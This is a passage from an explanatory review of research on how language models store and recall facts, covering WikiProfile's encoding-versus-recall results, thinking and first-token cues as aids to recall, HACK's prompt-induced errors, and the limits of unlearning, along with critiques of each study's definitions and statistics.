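| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 23.1% | 0.5% |
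| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 85.2% | 0.5% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95–98% of the facts. Calderon and colleagues report that these models could not recall 25–33% of facts without thinking, although their detailed results range from 24% to 34%. In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known.

Within the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% as size increased from 1 to 27 billion parameters, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. The team concludes that recall now limits the factual accuracy of the strongest models more than storage does. *Knowing Without Naming* (November 2026), which studies how models fail to produce particular words, already presupposes that recall is the bottleneck for facts.

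### How much of the gap comes from the definitions?

The definition of encoded is deliberately looser than the definition of known. A fact counts as encoded after one success out of two, but as known only after four out of four. Calderon and colleagues reason that reproducing a fact once shows that the model has stored it, whereas a model that knows the fact should answer correctly however someone asks.

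These rules would produce a gap even if the source text gave the model no help. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each task, 99% of facts (1 − 0.1²) would count as encoded, but only 66% (0.9⁴) would count as known.

GPT-5's results are close to this example, with 95% of facts encoded and 62% known without thinking. In practice, a model that answers one question about a fact correctly is more likely to answer another correctly, which narrows the gap. If a model passed either all or none of the tasks for each fact, the two figures would be equal.

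The team repeated the analysis with other pass marks, including one that required nearly all gradable responses to be correct, and reached the same conclusions. But this changed only what counts as passing a question and left the contrast between "any of two" and "all of four" in place.

The reverse questions also increase the share of encoded facts that count as not recalled. They are not paraphrases of the direct questions, so failing in only one direction is not a failure under paraphrase. Among the facts that GPT-5 had encoded, it passed both direct wordings for 82.9%, both reverse wordings for 74%, and all four for about 65%. The last figure would be 61% if results in the two directions were independent, so success in one direction only weakly predicts success in the other. With direct questions alone, GPT-5 would have failed to recall 17% of encoded facts, about half the 35% under the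 full definition.

A fairer comparison would apply the same rule with and without the source text, for example by requiring models to succeed on both tasks with the text and on both direct questions. Any remaining difference would be better evidence that the source text helps models produce facts they otherwise fail to recall.

In 104 statistical tests, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in overall success rates between questions that closely follow Wikipedia's wording and more natural ones. Individual answers could still have differed between the two wordings.

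### Rare facts and reverse questions

Three other results, the first about rare facts, might show that the gap is more than a product of the definitions. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth, a difference of 5 points. Among encoded facts, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a difference of 21 points. The team concludes that models usually encode rare facts but have trouble recalling them.

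However, the rules could also produce this pattern. Suppose the model passed each task independently, with a 96% chance for popular facts and an 89% chance for rare ones. It would then count as recalling about 85% of popular facts and 63% of rare ones, which matches the measured rates, and as encoding 99.8% and 98.8%. A modest difference in general difficulty almost disappears under the "any" rule and grows under the "all" rule. The results show that rare facts are harder for the model, but comparing the two gaps does not show why.

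Multiple-choice tests provide better evidence. Earlier researchers found that a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often cannot answer a question that starts from B, a failure known as the reversal curse. For example, a model may say where Oasis played their first gig but fail to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. In WikiProfile, almost every model did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when it had to produce the answer itself. When the models chose from four options, nine of the 13 did better on reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well in both directions.

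Blind guessing cannot explain this, because a guesser would get more than half of eight responses right on only 2.7% of questions. Eliminating wrong options could explain some of it. In the Love and Money example, one wrong option for the reverse question is Friends Again, a band the question already mentions.

The options also let the model use the direction it has learned, from band to bassist. It can take "Love and Money" from the list, recall that Bobby Paterson was the bassist, and choose that option. This would mean the fact is stored, which supports the team's main claim. The team also describes models as aware of the association in both directions, but this would not show that the model has learned to get from Paterson to the band.

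### Thinking as an aid to recall

Comparing a model's recall with and without thinking gives a more direct test, because the questions and the pass rule stay the same. Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro's recall rose by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones. GPT-5's recall rose by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which narrowed the gap between them from 9 points to 2.

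In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of encoded facts but at most about 20% of facts that were not encoded. Calderon and colleagues argue from this that thinking helps models retrieve what they have stored. Some of the contrast probably comes from how close the model was to passing on each fact. A fact can be encoded but not known because the model narrowly failed one question of four, whereas on a fact that is not encoded, the model failed even with the source text in the prompt. Any general improvement would turn more of the narrow failures into passes. Comparing facts on which the model had failed the same number of questions would help rule out this explanation.

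Thinking could also help by making answers more varied, which gives a model more chances to guess correctly. The strongest reasoning models gave correct answers more consistently with thinking, which is evidence against this explanation for them. More varied guessing could explain the results for the three larger Gemma 3 models, which the team only prompted to reason step by step. These models became more likely to give at least one correct answer but less likely to be right nearly every time.

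In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) examined why thinking helps even when a question needs no chain of reasoning. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this raised single-try accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions about people, places and works. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the additional computation seems to matter. The repeated phrase contains no facts, so it is hard to explain the improvement as the model working out an answer from new information.

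Real reasoning helped more than filler, partly because the model wrote down related facts. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, it listed the earlier kings and then gave the right name. The team removed statements that gave away the answer from such lists and gave the model the remaining facts with reasoning turned off. It still did better than with filler of similar length. The list of kings may have helped by ruling out nine names as well as by prompting recall of the tenth.

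Recalling related facts can also lead a model to a wrong answer if those facts are false. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of final answers were correct when every checkable fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions could cause both the false facts and the wrong answers, but a difference in accuracy remained among attempts at the same question.

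Gekhman and colleagues mainly measure whether at least one of up to 100 answers is correct. Guessing can seriously inflate this measure, because a 1% chance of guessing correctly becomes a 63% chance of at least one correct guess over 100 independent tries. Their single-try results are better evidence of recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models do not reason about facts as well as they could by default, and that reinforcement learning can teach them to do it better.

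### Giving the model the start of the answer

People who have a name on the tip of their tongue can often produce it after hearing the first sound. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (October 2026) gave 16 open models a similar cue by supplying the first token of the correct answer and letting the model continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on English questions whose answers had at least two tokens.

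The token is also a hint. A model given "P" as the start of the host city of the 1900 Olympics could guess Paris. To separate recognition from guessing, the team gave four models two starts for each question. One was correct, and the other began the answer to a different question of the same type. The models had assigned the two starts about equal probability, and their leading candidates included neither the correct start nor any part of it.

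The models continued the correct start more confidently on 60–67% of questions, against 50% expected by chance. If they recognised some correct starts and chose at random on the rest, they recognised between 20% and 33% of the correct starts. This is good evidence that models sometimes store answers they do not produce, and it does not depend on WikiProfile's definitions. It also suggests that much of the improvement from supplying the first token comes from the hint it gives.

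Without help, the models usually gave a higher probability to their own wrong opening to an answer than to the correct one. Users therefore cannot get the same benefit by asking a model to try different first letters and choose the most confident answer.

### HACK: errors on facts a model had answered reliably

WikiProfile tests whether a model that fails on a question has stored the answer. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) started with questions that models had answered reliably and looked for harmless prompts that made them fail. The study tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which contains questions that people typed into Google.

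Each model answered every question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at temperature 0.5. The team treated a fact as known if all six answers were correct and as absent if none were. Only 3–6% of questions got a mix of correct and incorrect answers.

They then added text such as an instruction to be accurate, a hesitant user's request for help, or a story about students taking a test. The models gave wrong answers to 3.7% to 13.9% of the questions they had answered correctly all six times. After an instruction to be fully correct and factual, Gemma called a solid with five flat faces a "pentagon" instead of a "pentahedron". After a similar instruction, Mistral changed the location it gave for the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific.

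The number of worked examples may also have contributed, since the original prompts contained three and the new ones contained one. Adding the same text to prompts with three examples would separate the two effects.

Six correct answers are also weaker evidence of firm knowledge than they seem. Suppose a model gives the right one-token answer a probability of 70% and a single wrong answer 30%. Sampling at temperature 0.5 raises the chance of the right answer to 84%, so the model would pass all six tries 43% of the time. Some of the "known" facts could therefore be ones where a small change of prompt was enough to change the answer.

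Simhi and colleagues used steering to check their categories. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal activity on correct and incorrect answers, then added this difference to the model's activity as it answered. Steering provides no new facts, so it should mainly help when the model already stores the answer. It corrected up to 22% of errors on known facts, but under 8% of errors where the model appeared to lack the knowledge.

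This is evidence that the two groups really differ, but it does not show that every error in the first group was a recall failure, since steering left about four-fifths of them uncorrected. In that group, the correct answer was probably already among the model's most likely answers, so even random changes might have corrected some of the errors. Testing random changes of the same size as the steering would measure this.

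In 9–43% of the errors on known facts, depending on the model, dataset and measure of certainty, the model's certainty was above a threshold chosen to separate correct answers from errors. A system that declines to answer only when the model is uncertain would miss these errors, even though the model could have given the correct answer under another prompt.

Different models also failed on mostly different facts. Among facts that two models had both learned, only 9–16% of the errors that either made were shared. This agrees with Cao and colleagues' finding that the worst wording for one model is rarely the worst for another.

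The main experiments used only three small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The certainty tests added versions trained to follow instructions and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. All of these are far less capable than the leading models of December 2026, so the 3.7–13.9% range should not be applied to those leading models. The team also caused the errors deliberately, so the range does not estimate how often ordinary users would encounter such errors.

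### Does the difference matter to users?

On one view, researchers should measure how often answers are wrong or unstable and leave the cause aside, because a user wrongly told that Anne Redpath died in London is misinformed whether the model never learned the answer or failed to recall it. Ganesh and colleagues take this approach with their measure of prompt multiplicity, which puts guesses and recall failures in the same class.

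Estimates of harm to users don't need to distinguish missing knowledge from failed recall, because a given error rate is equally serious in either case. Search can also correct both kinds of error if it finds a reliable source and the model uses it.

The cause of an error matters more to a developer who wants a better closed-book model. If WikiProfile's categories are roughly right, fixing every encoding failure in GPT-5 would affect only 4% of the benchmark's facts, while better recall without thinking could affect about a third. But a developer can also compare remedies directly. Thinking that reliably corrects an error is useful even if nobody can tell whether the model recalled the answer or worked it out.

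When a developer wants to remove private or dangerous information from a model, any correct answer matters, whatever the prompt and however rarely it appears. A model that no longer gives the information when asked directly may still give it in another format or after reasoning. Elhelo and colleagues found that reasoning often restored answers after they had switched off the parts a model used to answer directly, so a failure to answer a direct question does not prove that the information is gone.
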